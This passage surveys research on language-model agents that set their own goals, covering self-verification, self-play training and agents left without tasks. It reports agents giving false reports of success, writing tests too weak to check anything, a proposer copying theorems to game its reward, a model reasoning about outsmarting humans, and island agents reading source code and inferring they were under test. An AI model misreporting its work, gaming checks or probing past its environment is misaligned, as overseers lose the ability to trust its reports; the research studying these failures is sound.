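Almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks ended with a false report of success, but only 3% did in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This fits the idea that an independent check discourages false reports, but the evidence comes from one type of task that may differ in other ways, and Advani treats the idea as a hypothesis.

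Advani then asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to pick out the false successes. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt. The judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of completion, and rated failures the agent admitted as worse than failures it reported as successes. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's score from 0.58 to 0.64. Giving that judge the full task specification did not raise its score further.

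A simple classifier based on the words in the conversation scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Such a detector would therefore soon become less reliable for an agent that keeps inventing new kinds of goal. The five judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models might do better.

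LMA3's judge is less exposed to false reports because its transcript consists of commands and the kitchen's responses. A related problem can arise in robots controlled by language models, which may be wrong about what they have done. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared what such agents believed they had done with the state of the simulator and found discrepancies large enough to affect the agents' usefulness.

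### Models that judge their own work

A model that judges its own work may also rate it too generously. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix bugs in real software and rate each fix from 0 to 10 for correctness. They then ran tests to see which fixes worked, and measured how likely the models were to rate a working fix higher than a broken one.

| Where the model rated its own fix | Score |
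|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In a later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| In the same response that contained the fix | 0.89 |

The loss came mainly from higher ratings for broken fixes. The bias depended on the code appearing in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was stronger when the model had written the code. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. In another test, where hidden instructions had led the model to write insecure code, the bias made it five times as likely to approve that code.

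A fresh context is therefore an easy improvement. Voyager's critic already had one, since it ran as a separate call and never saw the program. But a fresh context doesn't supply missing evidence. Advani's judges also started fresh but had to work from a record of the conversation, whereas the judges that Khullar and colleagues tested could examine the fix itself.

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a system in which one Claude agent builds an application and another judges it by opening it in a browser and clicking through it as a user would. Before the builder writes any code, the two agree on what will count as done. For one part of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria.

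A single agent given the same one-sentence request produced a game that did not respond to the player's input, while the larger system produced a playable one at more than 20 times the cost. This was only one comparison, and the larger system also had a planning agent, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

The separate judge was also lenient at first. It found real faults, decided they were unimportant and approved the work anyway. Rajasekaran spent several rounds comparing its verdicts with his own and rewriting its prompt, though he found this much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. With a newer model, the judge was worth its cost only on tasks that the builder could not do reliably alone, which are also the tasks with the highest share of false approvals in the earlier calculation.

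### Tests that the agent writes

A confident message can't change the result of an executable test, but an agent can write a test that proves very little. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote to calculate how a solid object moves under load. Luna's test allowed an error larger than the movement itself, so a program that always answered zero would have passed. Luna's program passed this test but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. In 15 cases, agents changed their code after testing it and submitted the new version without testing it again.

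A test can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write checkers for other agents' work and examined 16 with a requirement the task did not justify, such as a limit on which files a correct solution could change. The agents had tested their checkers, but they had tested eight of them only on correct solutions that happened to meet the extra requirement, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. An agent that used such a checker for its own goals would mark real successes as failures and could give up a skill it already has.

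Agents can understand what they are testing and still write inadequate tests. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), 88% of the tests that agents wrote from a specification were valid, meaning that a correct program passed them. But the sets of tests were often too small and missed combinations of inputs that would have exposed a faulty program.

Asking for more tests may not help much either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts to fix software issues, including 2,000 with prompts that changed the agents' usual testing habits. According to the review *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), the agents wrote tests about as often when they failed as when they succeeded, and prompting them to write more or fewer made no significant difference. Many of the tests printed information for the agent to read without checking it against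 an expected value.

### Saving the outcome as the test

Liu and colleagues' system creates a test for each new goal without using a model to judge results or write tests. An agent explores an environment, chooses a task, carries it out and writes a description of it. The software saves the changes the agent made. A second agent then starts from the same point with only the description, and succeeds if it makes the same changes.

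The method resembles hindsight relabelling because the goal comes from a state that an agent has reached. That guarantees the state is reachable, and the test exists as soon as the goal does. The description may still be wrong or incomplete. A simple filter rejects tasks that name an object or app that does not appear in the first agent's attempt, but it doesn't detect when the description leaves out something that matters. For example, if the description says to put a knife away without naming a drawer, the second agent could choose a sensible drawer and still fail.

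The test also limits which goals the agent can set, as Voyager's critic did. The first agent can only set tasks that it has just completed, in an environment whose state the software can save and compare. It could set the task of putting a potato in the fridge, but if it tried to cook an appealing meal, the saved state would include the ingredients but not whether anyone would want to eat the meal.

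## Training language models on tasks they propose themselves

SIMA 2 learned from its own attempts at tasks, but the model that set those tasks was prompted rather than trained to do so. Self-play training also trains the task-writer. The model writes tasks as the *proposer* and attempts them as the *solver*, and the rewards for both roles are used to update its weights. Researchers hope this loop can keep improving a model when people can no longer write enough good problems for it.

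### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model in both roles on programming puzzles. The only puzzle they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer reads six earlier puzzles and writes a new program and an input for it, under an instruction to make something different.
2. Python runs the program to obtain the output. The puzzle counts as valid only if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of forbidden modules and gives the same output twice.
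3. The solver attempts the puzzle eight times and Python checks the answers, which gives a solve rate.
4. The proposer earns a reward based on the solve rate, the solver earns 1 for a correct answer, and one update trains the model on both roles.

Suppose the program drops the even numbers from a list and adds up the rest. For the input [3, 4, 5], Python returns 8. The loop can turn this into three kinds of puzzle:

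| Puzzle | What the solver sees | What the solver must supply | What Python checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [3, 4, 5] | The output | Whether the answer is 8 |
| Abduction | The program and 8 | An input | Whether the program returns 8 for that input |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | The program | Whether it also gives the right outputs for hidden inputs |

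In the abduction puzzle, [1, 7] is as good an answer as [3, 4, 5]. In all three cases, running a program produces the test before the solver starts, so no model has to judge the answer. The tests also limit which puzzles the proposer can set. The forbidden modules include Python's clock and random number generator.

### The proposer's reward

If $\bar r$ is the share of the eight attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

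$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Correct attempts | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 0.875 |
| 4 of 8 | 4/8 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

The proposer does best when the solver gets a puzzle right exactly once. That success shows that the solver can solve the puzzle, which regret-based methods use a second agent to establish.

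Eight attempts are a small sample, however. If the solver's true chance of solving a puzzle is 5%, all eight attempts will fail about two-thirds of the time and the proposer will earn nothing. For a true chance $p$, the proposer's average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, where the second term removes the cases with no success. This is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, so the proposer earns most, on average, from puzzles that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

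This reward measures difficulty, although Zhao and colleagues call it a reward for learnability. The proposer would get about 0.5 for a yes-or-no puzzle that the solver could only guess at, however long the solver practised. This is the coin-toss problem from the section on choosing goals.

### Results, and a worrying line of reasoning

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The average of its scores on standard coding and mathematics problems rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of the same size, trained on 57,000 collected problems, scored 48.6. The mathematics score alone rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. A model trained on 484,000 collected problems, most of them mathematical, still scored higher in mathematics, at 45.8. Larger models gained more from self-play, with 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter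 model and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

Most of the gain did not depend on training the proposer. In a test on the plain version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solver, while the same model wrote puzzles without being rewarded for them, still raised the score to 45.4.

Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B in the same loop, and it occasionally wrote reasoning that alarmed them. It once wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that the method still needs human oversight. One sentence does not show that the model would act on such an aim. But the rewards for both roles depend on the puzzles, the answers and the format of the responses, so nothing in the loop discourages such reasoning.

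### R-Zero: voting instead of running code

Most mathematics problems in ordinary language don't come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a vote instead. They started with two copies of one model and trained them in turn, one as proposer and the other as solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. With $\hat p$ as the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

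$$r = 1 - 2\,\lvert \hat p - \tfrac{1}{2} \rvert$$

This reward peaks at 1 when half the answers agree. At a rate of 1/8 it would be 0.25, whereas Absolute Zero's would be 0.875. Huang and colleagues chose one half because a right-or-wrong reward varies most at that point, and they argue theoretically that this variation is tied to how much the solver can learn. The solver then trains only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree. This removes questions that are too easy and many that are too vague to have a clear answer.

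Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48.6 to 53.7. With an untrained proposer, the two models reached 45.0 and 52.1. Training the proposer therefore added 4.9 points for the smaller model but only 1.6 for the larger one.

The vote became less reliable as the questions became harder. Huang and colleagues found that the share of winning answers that matched GPT-4o's fell from 79% in the first round to 69% and then 63%. The 4-billion-parameter model got worse after the third round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter version got worse after the first.

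Wrong answers cannot fully explain the decline. In a separate check, the smallest model started to decline when 71% of its voted answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on self-made data also makes a model lose variety and exaggerate its own biases. When one model played both roles, only 63% of its voted answers were right in the first round, against 71% with two models, and its performance declined from then on. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

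### Why self-play collapses

Researchers have often responded to such declines by redesigning the rewards. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether it matters more which tasks the solver trains on. They trained Qwen3-4B on deduction puzzles in a loop like Absolute Zero's and varied three parts:

- The *data gate* either admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or admitted everything in a readable format.
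- The solver earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts.
- The proposer earned a reward for difficulty, which the researchers measured against either the true output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed.

They also repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid program returns a single whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python puzzles and 0.53 in the small language. These were the results of the seven configurations:

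| Data gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Truth | Truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Truth | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Truth | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Truth | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python puzzles, every run with the gate learned, and every run without it ended below 0.01. With the gate, a solver that never saw a true output performed almost as well as one that had.

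The solvers rewarded for agreement fell into a self-consistency trap. Suppose the true output is 8 and the solver makes 16 attempts. If 12 attempts answer 8 and 4 answer 9, each 8 earns a reward of 12/16, or 0.75, and each 9 earns 0.25, so training pushes the model towards 8. But if 12 attempts answer 9, training pushes it towards 9 just as hard. The easiest way to increase the reward is to give the same answer every time. Once all 16 attempts agree, each earns 1, so training has no difference in reward to learn from, even if the answer is wrong. Without the gate, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy reached nearly 1.0 within about 200 steps, so the attempts almost always agreed and were almost always wrong.

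The solvers rewarded for the truth failed for another reason. Without the gate, the pool filled with Python programs that have no single right output, such as programs whose output depends on the order in which Python happens to list the items of a set. A reward for matching such an output is a poor measure of how well the solver reasons. In the small language, which has no ambiguous programs, these solvers stayed near their starting accuracy. The claim that no reward can replace the gate therefore holds for Python but not for every environment.

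Pu and colleagues also found that, when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, the Python runs collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used the true output. They explain that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver settles on a shared answer most easily for these. This does not fit well with their other observation, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. In the small language, the run whose proposer had access to the true output ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may not be general.

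Partly relaxing the check did damage that was hard to see at first. When Pu and colleagues let in 5% of the programs that failed it, the gap between reward and real accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy hardly moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but it fell to 0.004 at 40%. Scores on a broader test that included other kinds of task were still healthy at 40%, so they did not reveal the collapse.

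Under the strict gate, less than 1% of the proposer's puzzles entered the pool late in training, and learning stalled once the solver had worked through the stored ones. Pu and colleagues tried loosening the gate by admitting 5% of failed programs after 150 steps, but accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. They suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside instead.

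### CompassPlay: rewarding tasks that teach something

Two puzzles with the same solve rate can teach very different things, and a reward for difficulty cannot distinguish them. One direct solution is to train a copy of the solver on each group of puzzles and measure how much it improves, but this is expensive. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement from gradients. The gradient of a task is the direction in which training on it would move the solver's weights. The method compares the gradient $g$ of a new task with the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ of a set of reference problems:

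$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

The reward is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a model with two weights, the reference gradient might be (1, 0). A puzzle with gradient (4, 3) would then earn 0.8, and one with gradient (0, 5) would earn 0, even if the solver found both equally hard. Python still checks every answer, and only puzzles that the solver gets right in some but not all attempts can earn this reward.

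The coding experiment used 32 mathematics problems as the reference. These were never shown to the proposer, and the solver still practised only on code. Over three runs with each reward, the new reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 points in coding and 2.65 in mathematics compared with Absolute Zero's. The mathematics results varied between runs by about as much as the gain. The new reward also took 95 hours of GPU time, against 71 for Absolute Zero's. After 69 hours with each method, its lead was only about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

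In a second experiment, the models proved theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof served as the reference. By the 75th round, the proposer had learned to copy, and 96% of its eligible proposals were nearly identical to the theorem in its prompt, many with only the names changed. Copies align well with the original but teach the solver nothing new. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original cut the share of copies to below 0.5%. With this change, the system proved as many target theorems as one using a difficulty reward, with 40% less computation. After 150 rounds, though, the totals were almost equal, at 2,031 and 2,010 of 3,323 theorems, and *CompassPlay* reports only one run of each method.

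The reference problems also let a designer influence what the model practises without writing any of its tasks. In the coding experiment, 32 chosen problems steered the proposer throughout training.

### Explorer-Zero: tasks found by acting

Python can check a puzzle instantly, but an agent that uses apps or moves through a house may need dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Explorer-Zero, the system by Liu and colleagues described in the previous section, turns the final state of an agent's exploration into the test for a new task. It also trains the proposer and gives the solver credit for partial success.

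As the proposer carries out its task, it can mark subtasks, and the software saves the state after each one as a checkpoint. A solver that fails the whole task earns a reward equal to the fraction of checkpoints it reached. Suppose four attempts at a task with three checkpoints all fail. If only full success were rewarded, they would all earn 0, and a near miss would count the same as a hopeless attempt. With checkpoints, they might earn 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and training favours the attempt that earned 2/3.

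The proposer's reward has three parts. The first uses the same formula as R-Zero and peaks when half the attempts succeed, but success depends on the saved state instead of a vote. The second rewards each distinct subtask, and the third rewards each different type of action. A proposer might exploit the subtask reward by adding pointless subtasks, so Liu and colleagues traced which steps contributed to the final task. A larger share of steps contributed with the subtask reward than without it.

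They tested a model with 30 billion parameters on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. These are the percentages of tasks that it completed:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| Proposer writes tasks without acting, and a vote decides the outcome | 29.5% |
| Proposer acts in the apps | 45.8% |
| Proposer acts, and the solver gets partial credit | 59.7% |
| Tasks and tests written by people | 62.7% |
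| Self-play first, then tasks written by people | 69.2% |

Letting the proposer act gave the largest single improvement, and partial credit added nearly as much. In a simulated household, a smaller model went from 17% to 85% with self-play, but reached 96% when trained on tasks written by people.

### Why the proposer's tasks become alike

A model that writes many tasks tends to produce the kinds it finds most probable. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* described an agent that kept choosing to write calculators and prime-number checkers. Training can strengthen this tendency because the proposer gets more reward for repeating what was rewarded before. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 requests each and measured their variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds a collection contains. A collection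 split evenly among 12 completely different kinds would score 12. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and two other models scored lower. A set of only 175 example instructions scored 20.0. Putting such examples in the prompt raised the score to 29.1 with the best method.

Self-play systems therefore encourage the proposer to vary its tasks. R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by overlap in wording and subtracts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch in its group. If a quarter of the questions are near copies, each of them loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B fell from 49.1 to 45.8. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so it can't stop a slow drift towards the same topics over many rounds. Absolute Zero instead shows the proposer a sample of its past puzzles. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the sample with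 a fixed prompt, the mathematics score fell by 5 points.

### Why such training stays close to code and mathematics

Yu and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play and found that most concern areas where a program can check the answer. The loop uses that check to reject faulty tasks, reward the solver, and measure the solve rate, which the proposer uses to find the right difficulty. For a request such as "write a moving story", nobody can say what share of eight attempts succeeded. R-Zero doesn't run code, but it still depends on questions with one correct answer that a vote can find, and Huang and colleagues list creative writing and dialogue among the tasks it cannot yet handle.

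Training on self-proposed tasks in one domain can improve a model's performance in others. Training on Absolute Zero's coding puzzles improved performance in mathematics, and training on R-Zero's mathematics questions raised Qwen3-4B's average score on three tests of general reasoning from 26.3 to 31.2.

*J-Zero* (2026) tries to extend the loop to areas without a checker by training a judge alongside the proposer and solver, but this brings back false approvals. Even a reliable check doesn't measure whether a task was worth setting. Liu and colleagues point out that their saved states measure whether an agent completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate.

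## What language-model agents do when given no task

The proposer in a self-play system can write any puzzle, but its designers instruct it to write puzzles and reward it for hard ones. Even the agent that Nachkov and colleagues ran without a user's request was instructed to write itself a task first. Three other studies gave agents less direction to find out what they do by default. They could not remove all direction, because a language model needs some text before it can produce any. Each study therefore replaced the task with something else, and that choice affected the results.

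### Projects, self-experiments and reflection

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) has the sparsest set-up. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and said it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent ran in a loop. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a private note to itself, and the software started the next cycle with that note and the history so far. The agent could store memories and message a human operator, who replied but did not normally start a conversation. It had no other tools, so it could not run code.

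Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and found three patterns in the logs. Some agents invented a project and worked through it. Others ran experiments on themselves, and the rest reflected on their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Reflection on its nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
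| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One run of o3 began with ant colonies, which find short routes by leaving scent trails. The agent proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark paths to avoid, and turned it into an algorithm, a mathematical analysis and a Python program. Since it could not run the program, it worked through the code in text and found four bugs.

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a description of itself, then tested its self-knowledge by predicting its first action in the next cycle. It predicted that it would message the operator, but its first action was to reread the description. It then changed the experiment to predict only the type of action.

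In one run, Opus 4.1 started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank, and applied it to its own identity. It then moved on to theories of consciousness and ended by suggesting that a conversation might mean more because it is finite.

The operator influenced some of these runs. Opus 4.1 turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator questioned a connection it had drawn. Its ending came after the operator remarked that their exchange could not be an infinite game because he was mortal. Opus 4.1 sent the operator about eight messages per run on average, while o3 sent fewer than one, so the reflective runs also had more human input.

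Each model had only three runs, but the consistency is unlikely to be due to chance. If the choice of pattern had nothing to do with the model, three or more of the six models would each repeat a single pattern in all three runs at most about 3% of the time. Szeider also set the models' randomness very low, which makes repeated runs more alike, but this can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 had the lowest setting and still produced three different patterns. Every run used the same prompt, however, so the table may show only how each model responds to that wording.

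The prompt described the agent as existing in cycles, with memories that lasted between them. It described no other surroundings, so the agent's own situation was the most obvious subject. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from human-written text in the models' training data, and does not claim that any model is conscious.

Every model also rated all 18 histories on a ten-point scale, from no experience at all to full human consciousness. The ratings correlated only weakly across models, at 0.23, and the same history could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on the rater. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6, while Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9. A language model's rating of another agent's experience therefore depends mostly on which model gives it.

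No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. Szeider suggests that current models treat such limits as given. But the agents could only take notes and write to an operator, so they had few ways to challenge these limits, and their sessions lasted only ten cycles.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island and called the result Eko. Eko receives a text list of every object's position, size and shape, but no images. It can move, stop, jump, and pick up, place and throw objects. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and flat-topped hills, the tallest called the Spire. New cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough, but the instructions don't mention this.

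A file named SOUL.md told Eko that it was curious, got bored easily and loved exploring and learning. The first message was just "Begin". Every hour, the software cleared the conversation and reset the island, so only Eko's own files remained, including a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. Thirteen agents started from identical conditions and ran for 30 hours each.

The agents did not stay active on their own. The model often ended its turn as if it had finished, and the software then replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without the hourly reset, the agents also became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Cloos and colleagues conclude that Eko did not simply wait for instructions, but that conclusion applies only to a model that a program keeps prompting.

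The researchers also had to isolate each agent. In early runs, some agents read the island's source code or found other runs and began interacting with them. Some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing.

Agent 9's run illustrates the range of behavior. In its fourth hour it spelled "EKO" on the ground with 31 cubes, some of which it had made by throwing the rock. It then accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial to it. In later hours it used the ring as a basketball hoop and the rock as a bowling ball. From hour 15 it made a different pattern on the ground each hour, such as a sundial, a hexagram or the constellation Orion.

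Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 never went onto a hill and spent most of its run drawing figures with cubes. Some agents rested, answering each automatic message with a single full stop.

### Signs of play

Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with criteria from classic studies of play in people and animals. They looked only at what Eko does and left open whether it enjoys anything.

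| Sign of play | Example from the island |
|---|---|
| Self-made rules | Agent 1 placed eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop round the whole circle without touching the ground |
| Repetition with variation | Agent 12 drew a figure in 25 sessions in a row, checking its notes each time for a shape it had not yet made |
| Make-believe | Agent 10 laid out a clock face with twelve cubes and, at four o'clock, stood in it as the hour hand |
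| Activity for its own sake | Agent 1 took a walk among scattered cubes because the next reset would remove them |

A language model read the transcripts and listed every episode that showed at least one of these signs. It found 495 in the thirteen Opus runs, about 38 per run. The researchers had told it to count only actions on the island, regardless of what the agent wrote about them, and had said that finding no episodes was acceptable.

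In a separate comparison of the first ten hours, Claude Opus 5 scored the episodes of three Claude models without knowing which was which. Opus 4.7's total score on each sign was about five times that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The totals sum scores over all episodes, so a more active agent gets a higher total even if its episodes are no more playful. People might also score the episodes differently from Opus 5, which belongs to the same model family as the agents.

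The clearest case of an agent correcting itself involves a juggling record. Agent 10 wrote a program to throw two cubes into the air in turn and catch them. After the program reported ten perfect cycles, the agent recorded the success and built a "Juggler's Monument". It then tried for fifty cycles, and the program reported fifty successes in 2.4 seconds.

A thrown cube takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and found that its program was grabbing each cube again within about 80 milliseconds of letting go, before the cube had moved. Only the first cycle had been real. The agent cancelled the record, added a 2.4-second pause between cycles, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It added a correction to its log and rewrote the technique in its knowledge file.

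The agent ran this check without being asked and gained nothing from cancelling its own record. Its self-verification was also faulty. The program counted a catch whenever the pick-up command succeeded, and the agent accepted this test until it gave a physically impossible result. The agent might have kept a wrong but more plausible result in its notes.

### Tests against fresh agents

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving each one a goal and one hour in a fresh copy of the island. They compared these agents with thirteen others that had the same model and instructions but empty memory files.

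| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

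The model's weights never changed, so any advantage must come from the notes. The comparison does not show that agents learn more from play than from other kinds of experience, because no group spent the 30 hours on assigned practice or random movement.

Editing the notes confirmed that particular entries mattered. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers. To build more, an agent must make cubes by throwing the rock. When the researchers deleted every mention of this technique from Agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other goals did not change. They tested edited and unedited versions of three agents, with five runs per goal for each version. The results are good evidence about those three sets of notes, but three agents is a small sample.

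Six of the agents also discovered something the designers did not know. Agent 1 threw a cube straight up while jumping, and it rose about six units higher than the agent had predicted. The agent guessed that the cube had inherited the agent's own upward speed. If so, a throw made while falling should go lower than one made from the ground. The throw from the ground had reached a height of 19.6, while the throw made while rising reached 32.2 and the one made while falling reached 16.3.

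The guess was right. The island's code adds 35% of the thrower's velocity to each throw, which GPT-5.5 had included when it wrote the code from a general description. When the researchers deleted this technique from Agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire. It also got more objects onto the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

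The agents were less careful with some other explanations. One concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because it was aerodynamic, although the island has no air.

### False beliefs that limit goals

Notes can also make an agent worse. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high in the tallest-tower test, lower than any fresh agent's. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its towers got significantly taller after the researchers deleted this belief from its notes.

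Agent 12 recorded in its notes, as "verified", that a jump lifts the body only about two centimetres, and dismissed climbing as a waste of time. The other agents climbed hills by combining a jump with a move. The instructions in the knowledge file tell the agent to rewrite any belief it disproves, but this belief discouraged the attempts that would have disproved it, and Agent 12 kept it for all 30 hours.

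This limit on the goal space differs in kind from those in earlier sections. IMAGINE could not aim at flowers because it had no word for them. Agent 12 could easily have written "stand on the Spire" as a goal, but its own notes ruled it out. This may partly explain why it made so many drawings, which need no climbing.

### A plainer prompt and other models

An agent that reads in its SOUL.md file that it is curious may act curious because of the file rather than spontaneously, so Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without it. They also cut their own additions to the system prompt down to the locations of the agent's folder and the island's instructions. These agents took up about the same range of activities as the original thirteen.

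This control makes it unlikely that the description of Eko's character produced the variety. But the agents still received the automatic message about doing whatever they wanted and the original note-keeping instructions. Those instructions tell the agent to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute a hypothesis, which could well encourage experiments. The control also measured only the range of activities. The list of play episodes does not include these five runs, so it is unclear whether the signs of play were as common without the file.

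The choice of model made a larger difference. Cloos and colleagues gave ten agents the full SOUL.md file and ran five on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both groups took up far fewer activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded drawing on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their own files.

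This comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software, because each model ran in its own company's coding software. The list of activities also came from the agents' notes, and the GPT-5.5 agents' notes grew more slowly, so the list may leave out some of what they did. Even so, the judge that read the full transcripts found only about 15 episodes of play per run for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Kimi.

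### Choosing among six potions

Neither study compared the agents with people, but researchers have done so using the alchemy game from the section on interesting tasks. The game first appeared in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 study of people by Molinaro, Colas and colleagues. They designed it mainly to measure which goals people chose.

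Each of the six potions takes two or four ingredients from a set of four, added in the right order. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient one has 24. The flask either fills or stays empty, and the correct recipe never changes. Some potions share parts of their recipes, so solving one can help with another. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, players had 144 turns to brew whatever they liked before the surprise test. They got no extra money or credit for learning recipes.

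The researchers wanted to know what guides the choice of potion. Learning progress, as the section on choosing goals defined it, stays at zero until the first success. But a player who tries a wrong recipe has still ruled it out. The study calls this hidden advance *latent learning progress* and approximates it as

$$\mathrm{LLP}(g) = 1 - \frac{\text{different recipes tried for } g}{\text{possible recipes for } g}$$

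which drops to 0 once the player finds the recipe. The number therefore measures how much is left to search. For a two-ingredient potion, it is 0.75 after three different failures and 0.25 after nine, while the success rate is zero both times.

Models of players' choices that included this measure fitted the data from 175 people better than models with ordinary learning progress. Ten and colleagues had found that success rates and progress together predicted which monster families people chose, and the alchemy result suggests that people also track progress that has not yet changed their success rates. Players differed, partly according to whether they noticed the shared recipes.

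An artificial agent could use such a measure to distinguish a goal it has nearly solved from one it has barely tried when its success rate on both is zero. But the formula requires a known number of possible solutions, which a goal such as building a shelter does not have.

In 2026, Molinaro and colleagues ran five language models 50 times each on a text version of the game. One was Centaur, which its developers trained on psychology experiments to predict human choices. The table compares the models' averages with those of the 175 people. The last column shows how evenly a player spread the free turns over the potions, from 0 for using a single potion to 1.79 for using all six equally.

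| Player | Correct recipes in free play | Correct on the surprise test | Chose the same potion as last turn | Spread of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
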